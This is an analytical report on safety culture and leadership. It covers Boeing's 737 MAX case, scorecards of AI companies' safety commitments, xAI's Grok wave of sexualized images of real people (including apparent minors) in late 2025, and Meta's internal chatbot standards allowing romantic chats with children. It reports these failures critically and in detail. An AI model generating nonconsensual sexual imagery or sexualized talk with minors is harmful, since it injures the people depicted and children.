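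In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept three years' probation with an independent monitor. Judge O'Connor rejected the deal on December 5, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. On May 29, 2025, Boeing and the government signed the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), which required no guilty plea.

| | January 2021 agreement | May 2025 agreement |
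|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| Compensation for airlines | $1.77 billion, less sums already paid | None |
| Compensation for victims' families | $500 million | A further $444.5 million |
| Required spending on compliance, quality and safety | No set amount | At least $455 million |
| Outside check on compliance | None; Boeing reported to prosecutors | A consultant whom Boeing chooses |
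| Length | Three years | Two years |

The 2021 penalty equaled what Boeing had expected simulator training to cost. By itself, it only took back the saving, although the compensation was much larger.

Prosecutors defended the 2025 agreement by arguing that Boeing had made "meaningful progress" on compliance and that a trial was risky. Judge O'Connor found the claim about risk unserious because Boeing had signed a confession, and wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He still dismissed the case on November 6, 2025, because a judge cannot refuse a prosecutor's request merely for disagreeing with it. An appeals court rejected challenges by some of the families on March 31, 2026, and on May 22 declined to rehear them.

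### Boeing's record since then

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 29, 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue them for some aircraft in alternate weeks, while FAA inspectors issued them in the other weeks. Over eight months, inspectors found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's. The FAA (2026) therefore returned the task to Boeing for all MAX and 787 airplanes from July 20, 2026.

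Alternating weeks allowed a fairly good comparison, because the same factories built both sets of aircraft under the same managers. The comparison is evidence that Boeing's certifiers were no more lenient than the government's, at least while the FAA was watching. It doesn't show whether employees have become less afraid to report problems. The FAA says it will continue to assess Boeing's safety culture.

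Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) reported in September that Boeing had paid the fine earlier in the year. In November, the Transportation Department's inspector general began auditing how well the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*.

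### How much leadership explains

Boeing replaced much of its top leadership after the crashes, and the board backed ambitious safety reforms. If formal backing from the top were enough, the panel should have found that employees understood and trusted the reforms.

One explanation is that the new leaders' priorities had not changed as much as their policies. The executives' decision before the door-plug failure to keep aircraft moving supports this, since reducing out-of-sequence work would presumably have slowed deliveries. Another explanation is that Boeing could not do what its leaders wanted. The panel found that experienced staff had left or retired during the pandemic, and employees cannot follow procedures they don't understand. These explanations overlap, because executives also decide how many experienced people to keep and whether to rewrite confusing manuals.

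Competition clearly influenced the design of the MAX, which Boeing developed in response to a rival's airplane and sold partly on cheap pilot training. But the panel reviewed only Boeing, so the case can't show whether another manufacturer's executives would have handled the same pressure differently. The later improvement is just as hard to attribute, because the 2025 agreement credits Boeing with changes in leadership and structure but also notes that the FAA increased its oversight starting in January 2024.

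The case is stronger evidence against relying on a regulator to make up for leaders' priorities. Boeing faced binding rules, a criminal charge and government inspectors, and prosecutors still concluded that its executives had put production first.

### Why years of oversight missed the gap

Part of the answer is that the FAA and its expert panel looked at different things. The FAA could accept Boeing's safety management system in 2020 because the system's design met the standards. The panel agreed that the written procedures reflected those standards, but found the problem by asking people at every level what the procedures meant for their own work.

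Boeing's reporting channels were also a poor source of warnings. Staff who distrusted Speak Up took their concerns to managers, who did not always enter them in the safety system. An inspector who saw few reports there could have concluded that staff had few concerns.

Relevant information did not always reach the right people within the FAA. Boeing had told the staff who judged airworthiness that MCAS now worked at low speeds, but had not told the separate group that decided on training. FAA employees also told the panel that, in some cases, their own managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the agency's engineers and the delegated staff without consulting either group. The Department of Justice decided in 2021 that Boeing did not need an independent monitor.

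FAA employees also doubted whether Boeing's safety system would last, and the unions had already surveyed their members. But nobody collected that knowledge and compared it with Boeing's policies until an act of Congress required it. Auditors of AI companies could use the same method if they had similar access to staff.

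## Scorecards of AI companies' safety commitments

The expert panel that examined Boeing could interview employees at every level because Congress had ordered the review. Researchers who compare AI companies haven't had that access, so they mostly grade what the companies publish. Three scorecards from 2025 and 2026 cover most of the leading developers. One scores each company on "tone from the top", which appears to measure leadership directly.

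### Sixteen companies and the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed up to eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included red-teaming their models, which means having people try to make them fail or cause harm, and protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored how far each company had shown by the end of 2024 that it was keeping its commitments.

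The commitments are too vague to score directly. Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", for example, without saying what would count. The researchers therefore split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had taken the step. Work it had done but not disclosed earned nothing, and the researchers ignored leaks and news reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

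Two authors separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so even this simple scheme required a good deal of judgment.

Scores ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. The average was a little over half (54% in the paper's abstract, 53.3% in its results section, and 52.5% when calculated from the company scores listed there). Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17% according to the abstract but 22.9% according to the results. Only 17% is consistent with the paper's statements that eleven companies scored zero on this commitment and that none of the others met all three of its indicators. A zero doesn't prove that a company's security is poor, since the company may have good reason to keep its defenses secret. Some signatories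 also develop few models of their own.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 44.6%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. This would match Westphal and Zajac's finding that early adopters of executive incentive plans were more likely to intend to use them. But the White House had written the commitments for large model developers, most of which are in the first group. The second group includes a chipmaker and several business-software firms, so the difference in scores may reflect the companies' products rather than their sincerity.

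Companies could earn many of the points with little sacrifice. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises them. Fourteen companies received full marks for helping people identify AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

The indicator on trust and safety teams came closest to measuring enforcement, because it required evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection met it, Google partly by building safety assessments into its pre-launch process.

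The researchers also credited constructive steps when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Leadership as a line in a framework

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve companies' frameworks in an evaluation that they released in December 2025 and later revised. They did the work at SaferAI, an organization that had also helped one of the twelve, the Emirati company G42, to write its framework. Their 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion receives one of seven scores:

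- 0%: the framework does not mention the subject
- 10%: it barely acknowledges the subject
- 25%: it covers part of the subject, with few details
- 50%: it gives a fair amount of detail but leaves important gaps
- 75%: it gives substantial detail, with minor gaps
- 90%: it covers the subject comprehensively
- 100%: it meets the highest possible standard

A statement that the company "may" do something scores lower than one that it will. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 54%.

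Three of the criteria concern culture. For "tone from the top", the framework must clearly state the company's strong commitment to managing risk. The risk culture criterion covers measures such as training and safety drills. The criterion for speaking up covers whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture in which employees report violations.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speaking up |
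|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Nvidia | 25% | 75% | 10% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The scores for tone depend on a few sentences. xAI received 50% partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". Amazon also received 50%, for acknowledging that some capabilities could create severe risks and saying it aimed not to expose those capabilities. Google DeepMind described its framework as a complement to Google's existing safety practices, and the researchers found little else in it to count as a commitment by leaders.

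None of this shows what executives at these companies fund, reward or punish. A sentence in a framework is a leadership signal, but it takes little effort to write, and tone makes up less than 1% of a company's overall score under the researchers' formula.

The scores for speaking up are more useful because they reflect promises that someone could check. Anthropic said that staff could anonymously report violations to the executive in charge of its policy. It also promised to protect them from retaliation and to create a way to take complaints about that executive to the board. xAI promised to protect employees who report violations, including those who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety. A zero means only that the framework contains no such promise, so a company with an excellent whistleblowing policy in its employee handbook could still score zero.

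Other criteria concern who can overrule the executives, which mattered in the research on share buybacks. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but executives usually make the final decision. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, although its framework allows its leaders to make decisions without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. These gaps are better evidence of whether a company could hold its own executives to a policy than the scores for tone are.

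Two companies revised their frameworks during the evaluation. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework had named three internal councils that oversaw its safety decisions, and the revised version refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes. They add that weaker wording doesn't prove weaker practice, because a company can simplify its public document while strengthening what it does internally.

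### The July 2026 review

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes the broadest of these scorecards, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They considered companies' own documents and survey answers, news reports, and research papers, with a cutoff of June 3. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

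The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

The review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described the leading companies as having "quietly backed away". That description is unfair to Anthropic, which, as Stelling and colleagues note, explained its reasons at length when it removed its unilateral pledge in February 2026.

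There is a reasonable argument for conditions that refer to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, points out that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. The objection is that if every company measures itself against the others, any company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest.

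Four companies with different chief executives weakened the same kind of pledge, which suggests that they were responding to a shared pressure, such as competition, and not only to the attitudes of individual leaders. Leadership may still have mattered, since the executives at each company chose to make the change, and all four groups may have had similar priorities.

The overall grades barely reflect the retreat from safety commitments. Anthropic's grade was unchanged from December 2025, and Meta's rose from a D. A grade combines many indicators, so it can rise even when a company abandons one of its most important commitments.

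The reviewers also found that leaders' reassuring public statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The Future of Life Institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is the panel's judgment rather than a measurement, and lobbying against a law is different from breaking one's own policy. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the tone of a public document shows how leaders will act. The institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also wants Google DeepMind to establish who can stop a release, because it could not tell which internal body, if any, can do so independently of executives.

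According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, five of the nine companies completed the survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns, so a different panel might have graded less harshly.

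The article quoted a reply from only one company, Mistral, which said that the review penalized open models such as its own. Customers can download these models and add the safety controls they need. This is a reasonable objection to any indicator that rewards a developer for controlling how customers use its model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published a safety framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, Mistral had committed at a 2024 international summit in Seoul to publish one.

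### Comparing tone with compliance

Eight companies appear in both the White House study and the evaluation of frameworks. If leaders' signals determine whether companies keep their commitments, and the scores measure both well, companies with higher tone scores should tend to have higher White House scores. In the table, tied companies share the average of the ranks they occupy.

| Company | Tone score | Tone rank | White House score | White House rank |
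|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 1.5 | 80.0% | 2 |
| Amazon | 50% | 1.5 | 66.7% | 5.5 |
| OpenAI | 25% | 3.5 | 83.3% | 1 |
| Nvidia | 25% | 3.5 | 50.0% | 7 |
| Google (tone: Google DeepMind) | 10% | 6.5 | 76.7% | 3 |
| Microsoft | 10% | 6.5 | 73.3% | 4 |
| Meta | 10% | 6.5 | 66.7% | 5.5 |
| Cohere | 10% | 6.5 | 43.4% | 8 |

Anthropic does well on both measures and Cohere does badly on both. But Google and Microsoft have high White House scores despite having the lowest score for tone. Amazon ties for the best tone score but shares fifth place with Meta on the White House scores.

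The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.27, which is weak evidence of a relationship in a sample of eight companies. Randomly reassigning the tone scores among the companies would produce a correlation at least this high about a quarter of the time. The result also depends heavily on individual companies. The correlation falls to 0.03 without Anthropic and rises to 0.48 without Amazon.

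Scoring more companies would make a chance result less likely, but it wouldn't fix the other problems. Both scores come from documents that the companies wrote about themselves, much as workers in the safety-climate surveys rated both their boss and their own behavior. The timing is also wrong, because Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, while the Anthropic framework that Stelling and colleagues scored dates from May 2025. A signal sent in 2025 can't have caused compliance in 2024, although the framework's wording may reflect attitudes that executives already held.

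A company's overall framework score is a much better guide to its White House score than tone is. For the same eight companies, the two scores have a rank correlation of 0.86. Companies that take safety seriously may both write better frameworks and keep more of their promises. Or both scorecards may reward companies for publishing detailed documents, so that a company with a large policy staff does well on each. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because neither scorecard includes an independent measure of what the company did.

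### Promises and conduct

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company that does careful work but writes little about it, and overrate one that promises much but does little. They argue that outsiders can't tell these companies apart without independent audits.

xAI shows how far apart the results can be. It had one of the better scores for speaking up and shared the top score for tone. Yet it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests, after committing in its framework to share such results. The Future of Life Institute gave it an F for governance and accountability. The two scorecards cover different periods, so xAI may have changed in between. But the institute's reviewers also considered news reports and other outside evidence, while the evaluation of frameworks took the company's promises at face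 value.

Meta scored zero on speaking up because its framework does not address the subject. The score therefore reflected neither Meta's whistleblowing policy nor its treatment of critics. The Future of Life Institute considered the policy reasonable on paper but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

The White House study and the framework evaluation therefore measure disclosure and wording, and the institute's index adds publicly known conduct. None of them can show whether testers had enough time before a launch or whether an executive overruled the testers. Wording matters for enforcement because it determines what outsiders can hold a company to. For example, a company that says it "may" pause development does not violate that commitment by continuing.

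Scorecards can also change what companies write. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. Stelling and colleagues warn that public grading may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations. A company could raise its score for tone by adding a paragraph to its framework, but delaying a launch to finish a safety test would not affect that score.

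## xAI and the limits on Grok

xAI's framework shared the top score for tone and earned 75% for its promises on speaking up, but the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, openly disliked restrictions on AI models. Musk founded xAI in 2023. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot that people can use privately or tag in a post on the social media platform X, where it answers in public. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users had Grok produce sexualized images of real people on a huge scale. Most showed women, many of whom had not consented, and some appeared to show children. xAI owned X as well as Grok. Musk's SpaceX has since bought the company, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.

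### A late framework with a narrow scope

xAI (2025) dated the first draft of its risk management framework February 10, 2025, and said it planned to release an updated version within three months. xAI (2025) repeated the promise in a copy dated February 20. The final version is dated August 20, three months after the later of those deadlines.

The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it placed no limits on anything xAI was then building or selling. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed this out in May, according to *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. The group also noted that the draft did not explain how xAI would identify and carry out safeguards, a core part of the document the company had signed at the Seoul summit. While the final framework was overdue, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) reported in July. The company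 published its first model card with the final framework, according to ailabwatch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

In the August version, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. ailabwatch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment and said that xAI had not replied.

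The company also promised to review whether it was following the framework and to let employees report breaches anonymously. It said it monitored Grok's public activity on X and responded rapidly to the risks the framework covers. But those risks are mainly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with a focus on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The framework doesn't mention sexualized images of real people. Its closest provision is a general policy of training models to refuse requests that show clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes.

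Two written policies applied more directly. xAI's acceptable use policy banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualization of children, and X had a "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation. Sexualized images of children clearly broke these rules, but an image of an adult in a bikini may not count as pornographic, so part of the wave may have broken no written rule.

On December 30, while the wave was under way, xAI (2025) issued a new framework and stated that it complied with SB 53. The framework kept the opening line that had helped xAI's score for tone. In the revision of June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) described its AI as "built with rigorous safety and security at every stage of development".

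### What Musk said in public

In February, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had fewer guardrails than some competitors and that Musk said this made it a "maximally truth-seeking AI". In August, Musk posted that "spicy mode", a setting for sexualized content, had helped new technologies such as VHS succeed. *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, Gold's CNN report from early January 2026, says that Musk reposted pictures of himself and other people in bikinis as the image wave began.

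Musk's tone changed when the public objected. On January 3, he wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Later that month, he said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that xAI immediately fixed any bug that users exploited. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, also quotes him as saying that Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" in the United States.

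On February 11, Musk told an all-hands meeting that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", and later posted the meeting on X, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). His remark was a clear signal about speed, but it came too late to have caused the lapse.

These statements show that Musk wanted Grok to refuse less often than its rivals and saw adult content as a way to attract users. None of them endorsed sexual images of children or of people who had not consented.

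### What staff said Musk wanted

Most accounts of what Musk told staff in private come from anonymous sources. One source told Gold that Musk had "been unhappy about over-censoring" for a long time. The same source said that at a meeting in the weeks before the controversy, Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator. A second source said that staff had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content, including with Musk.

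Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people said that Musk championed a metric, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok. Three said that xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing data, so that the model would not learn to produce it. Two people said the company had changed that rule by summer 2025. The reporters also obtained a waiver in which xAI asked workers to accept exposure to sexual and violent content. The waiver is better evidence than the interviews because it is a dated company document, though it shows only that xAI planned to work with such material.

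A former employee told The Verge that Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship and wanted the model to be "more unhinged", according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. The Decoder repeated another quotation from The Verge's reporting: "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." Similar complaints reported by three news organizations are more persuasive than a report from one, but the organizations may have spoken to some of the same people, and former employees may hold grudges.

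One former employee, the engineer Devin Kim, has made accusations under his own name. He sued in June 2026, claiming that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a planned presentation on safety to its leaders, for complaining that it did not prioritize safety. Bloomberg reported the claim, which remains an allegation, in *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). If it is true, xAI fired him a month after promising to protect employees who reported breaches of its framework. However, that promise covered anonymous reports, and Kim says he complained to his supervisors.

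### How many images

The most widely cited figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit. It examined a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok generated between December 29 and January 8. From this sample, it estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in those 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026).

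The figure of 23,000 is an estimate based on about 100 images in the sample, though it is sometimes repeated as a count. Chance alone could make it around 20% too high or too low, and judging age from a generated picture adds more uncertainty. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives a lower total of at least 1.8 million, but that covers only sexualized images of women, over nine days.

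AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, studied a partly earlier period, from December 25 to January 1. It found that 53% of the images of people it analyzed showed someone in underwear, a bikini or similar clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. All these estimates suggest that making such images was a common use of the product rather than a few isolated failures.

### Whether the signal explains the lapse

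Musk's public preference for fewer restrictions came before the wave, so the case passes the first of the four tests. But the lapse may have started long before December. A worker on Grok's image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to "undress" someone were common from spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. Musk's February 2025 remarks predate those requests, but the post about VHS and the reported meeting do not.

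Better restrictions would also have had drawbacks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can scan images for children and make its model more cautious when it finds one. But this slows responses, takes more computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. Grok also gained users during the controversy. Its average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than in the same period of December, although publicity from the scandal and a new model may each have contributed.

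Musk's attitude toward refusals could have affected the images even without an order to allow abuse. Engineers who expect the chief executive to be angry about refusals have a reason to loosen a filter, and a filter that refuses fewer harmless requests will usually let more harmful ones through. The company's published instructions to Grok were permissive. They told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage, according to Virginia's lawsuit against the company, as described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). No public document shows an engineer loosening a restriction to please Musk.

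Comparing companies is more useful here than in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI also prohibited using its models to make content that exploits children, and the largest AI companies typically had strict limits on generating and editing images. These companies competed in the same market as xAI, so competition alone can't explain why Grok was different. xAI may have felt more pressure to stand out, though, because Grok had lagged far behind ChatGPT. Rivals had failures too. For example, researchers found videos of apparent minors in sexualized clothing on OpenAI's Sora app. Grok was also unusual in letting anyone with an X account edit a stranger's photograph and publish the result on X.

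A small safety team and a hurried product could explain much of the lapse even if Musk had said nothing. According to two people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. In early December, three senior employees announced they were leaving: the heads of product safety, reasoning safety, and the team responsible for Grok's personality and behavior. Gold doesn't report their reasons. Also in December, xAI merged its editing tools into X.

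X's safety teams had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. Their usual method of detecting child abuse images, which compares uploads with a database of known ones, did not work on newly generated pictures. An executive who cared about safety could also have run into these problems.

But executives decide how many people to hire, so the small team is also a signal. The timing of the launch is more ambiguous. Keeping the editing tools off X until the company had replaced its departing safety leaders would have been a sacrifice, but the public record doesn't show whether anyone proposed it to Musk. Understaffing also doesn't explain the decisions to train on sexual material and promote spicy mode, which took effort.

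In a November 2026 statement to Silverman, the company blamed users, saying that people who tried to make such images had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had "acted promptly" to tighten its protections and that its software now checks every prompt and image. Some users did trade prompts for getting around Grok's limits, according to Virginia's lawsuit. But AI Forensics found that ordinary words such as "put", "remove" and "bikini" were common in requests, and a user who gets an image by plainly asking for it has not circumvented any safeguard.

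### Restrictions after the outcry

Warnings inside the company seem to have had little effect. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. In June 2025, a post on X about Grok undressing women received more than 27 million views. Six months later, the company made the tools available to everyone on the platform.

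The known restrictions on using Grok to undress people in images followed complaints from outside the company. On January 1, an xAI employee told a user who had objected that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. Authorities in India, Malaysia, Britain and the EU then raised concerns. By mid-January the company had limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, according to CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026). Critics said this turned the abuse into a paid service. On January 14, X announced that it had stopped Grok's X account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

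Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make such images in the separate Grok app after the announcement. Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualized images even when users said the person depicted had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told PBS that the company seemed to be adding safeguards gradually in response to regulatory and public pressure, but that effective safeguards are hard to build even for a company acting in good faith.

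xAI appears to have had restrictions before January, since Musk was reportedly complaining about some of them. The sequence suggests that outside pressure can lead to tighter rules under a chief executive who dislikes them. After the scandal, xAI also advertised new safety jobs, including one for building systems to detect abuse and protect children. The company did not answer the Post's detailed questions, and it sent Gold only an automatic email reading "Legacy Media Lies".

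### Regulators in California, Britain and the EU

California's attorney general opened an investigation in early 2026. Oregon and Virginia sued the company on November 23, accusing it of misleading consumers about its safeguards. Oregon's complaint alleges that Grok lacked adequate pre-release testing, filters and independent evaluation. It also cites a rise in the two companies' reports of suspected child exploitation, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. These figures are for reports, not confirmed images, and can rise because of better detection as well as more abuse.

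In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened a case against X on January 12. Three days later it called X's changes a "welcome development" but said it would continue the case, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) records that Ofcom also planned to test X and Grok from its own accounts in February and March, a check that does not depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

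On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. By then, X had fixed a separate fault Ofcom had raised, which let some users see pornography without proving their age. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists no provisional finding against X. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom cannot currently investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the law does not cover that kind of generation.

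The EU had fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches of transparency rules unrelated to Grok, according to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026). On January 26, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) announced a new investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features. That investigation was still undecided on December 3, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reviewed the annual risk reports that EU law requires from X. X wrote those reports itself and decided which services they covered. None of the three reports had assessed Grok as a risk, and one had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

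## Meta's rules for chatbots that talk with minors

xAI had written rules against sexualizing children, and Grok broke them. At Meta, an internal rule permitted conduct that the company disowned once a reporter asked about it. Staff who followed that rule exactly could still have trained a chatbot to flirt with a child, so stricter enforcement would not have helped.

### What the standards allowed

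In August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed an internal Meta document titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined which chatbot behavior staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. It allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story. It also let them generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

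*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* notes that the standards made it unacceptable to describe sexual actions to a child during roleplay. Whoever wrote the passage had evidently thought about where to set this limit, so the passage is hard to explain as an oversight.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the standards, as did its chief ethicist. The document is long enough that an approver may never have read that passage. Still, a company relies on these people to catch such a rule, and none of them kept it out.

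The standards described answers that staff should accept, which were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable." Such standards can still affect a product, because people training a chatbot have little reason to correct an answer that their instructions call acceptable.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children, and said the document did not comply with its broader policies. Senator Edward Markey complained in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company had not revised the standards until the press exposed them. Markey had already written to Zuckerberg about Meta's chatbots in September 2023.

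### What staff proposed and what Zuckerberg reportedly decided

The published excerpts from the standards don't show who wanted the limit set there. Evidence about executives emerged in late January 2026, when a filing in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta made internal emails and messages public. The emails and messages concern AI companions, chatbots with a personality that users can treat as a friend or partner. According to Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*, a reprint of a Reuters report, the documents indicate that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned could engage in sexual interactions. The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable guardrails.

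Zuckerberg supported some limits. According to an internal summary from February 2024 described by Storyboard18, he wanted companions to be less restricted than safety teams had proposed, with an emphasis on "choice and non-censorship". He still wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, supported stopping adults from creating underage romantic companions, and Meta says that Zuckerberg gave the same direction.

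The clearest disagreement was over parental controls. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes an employee's message saying that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that the leaders of the generative AI group had pushed back, "stating Mark decision". This was in March 2024, when staff were working on romantic chatbots that users under 18 would be able to use. In an email, Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, also criticized the company's approach to sexualized companions.

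Meta accused the state of cherry-picking documents and argued that even those showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit companions not be available to younger users.

Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages, so his views come secondhand. A manager could have invoked his name to end an argument even if Zuckerberg had barely considered the question. The effect on staff would have been much the same, because they would have believed that the decision came from the top and further argument was pointless. The message about parental controls is therefore better evidence of a leadership signal than of what Zuckerberg thought.

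His reported concern about censorship resembles Musk's complaint about "over-censoring" at xAI. Both men ran social networks, where removing a post means silencing a user. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, distinguished between a company letting users post troubling material and producing it itself. Stricter rules for companions would mainly have restricted Meta's own product, though they would also have limited what users could ask of it.

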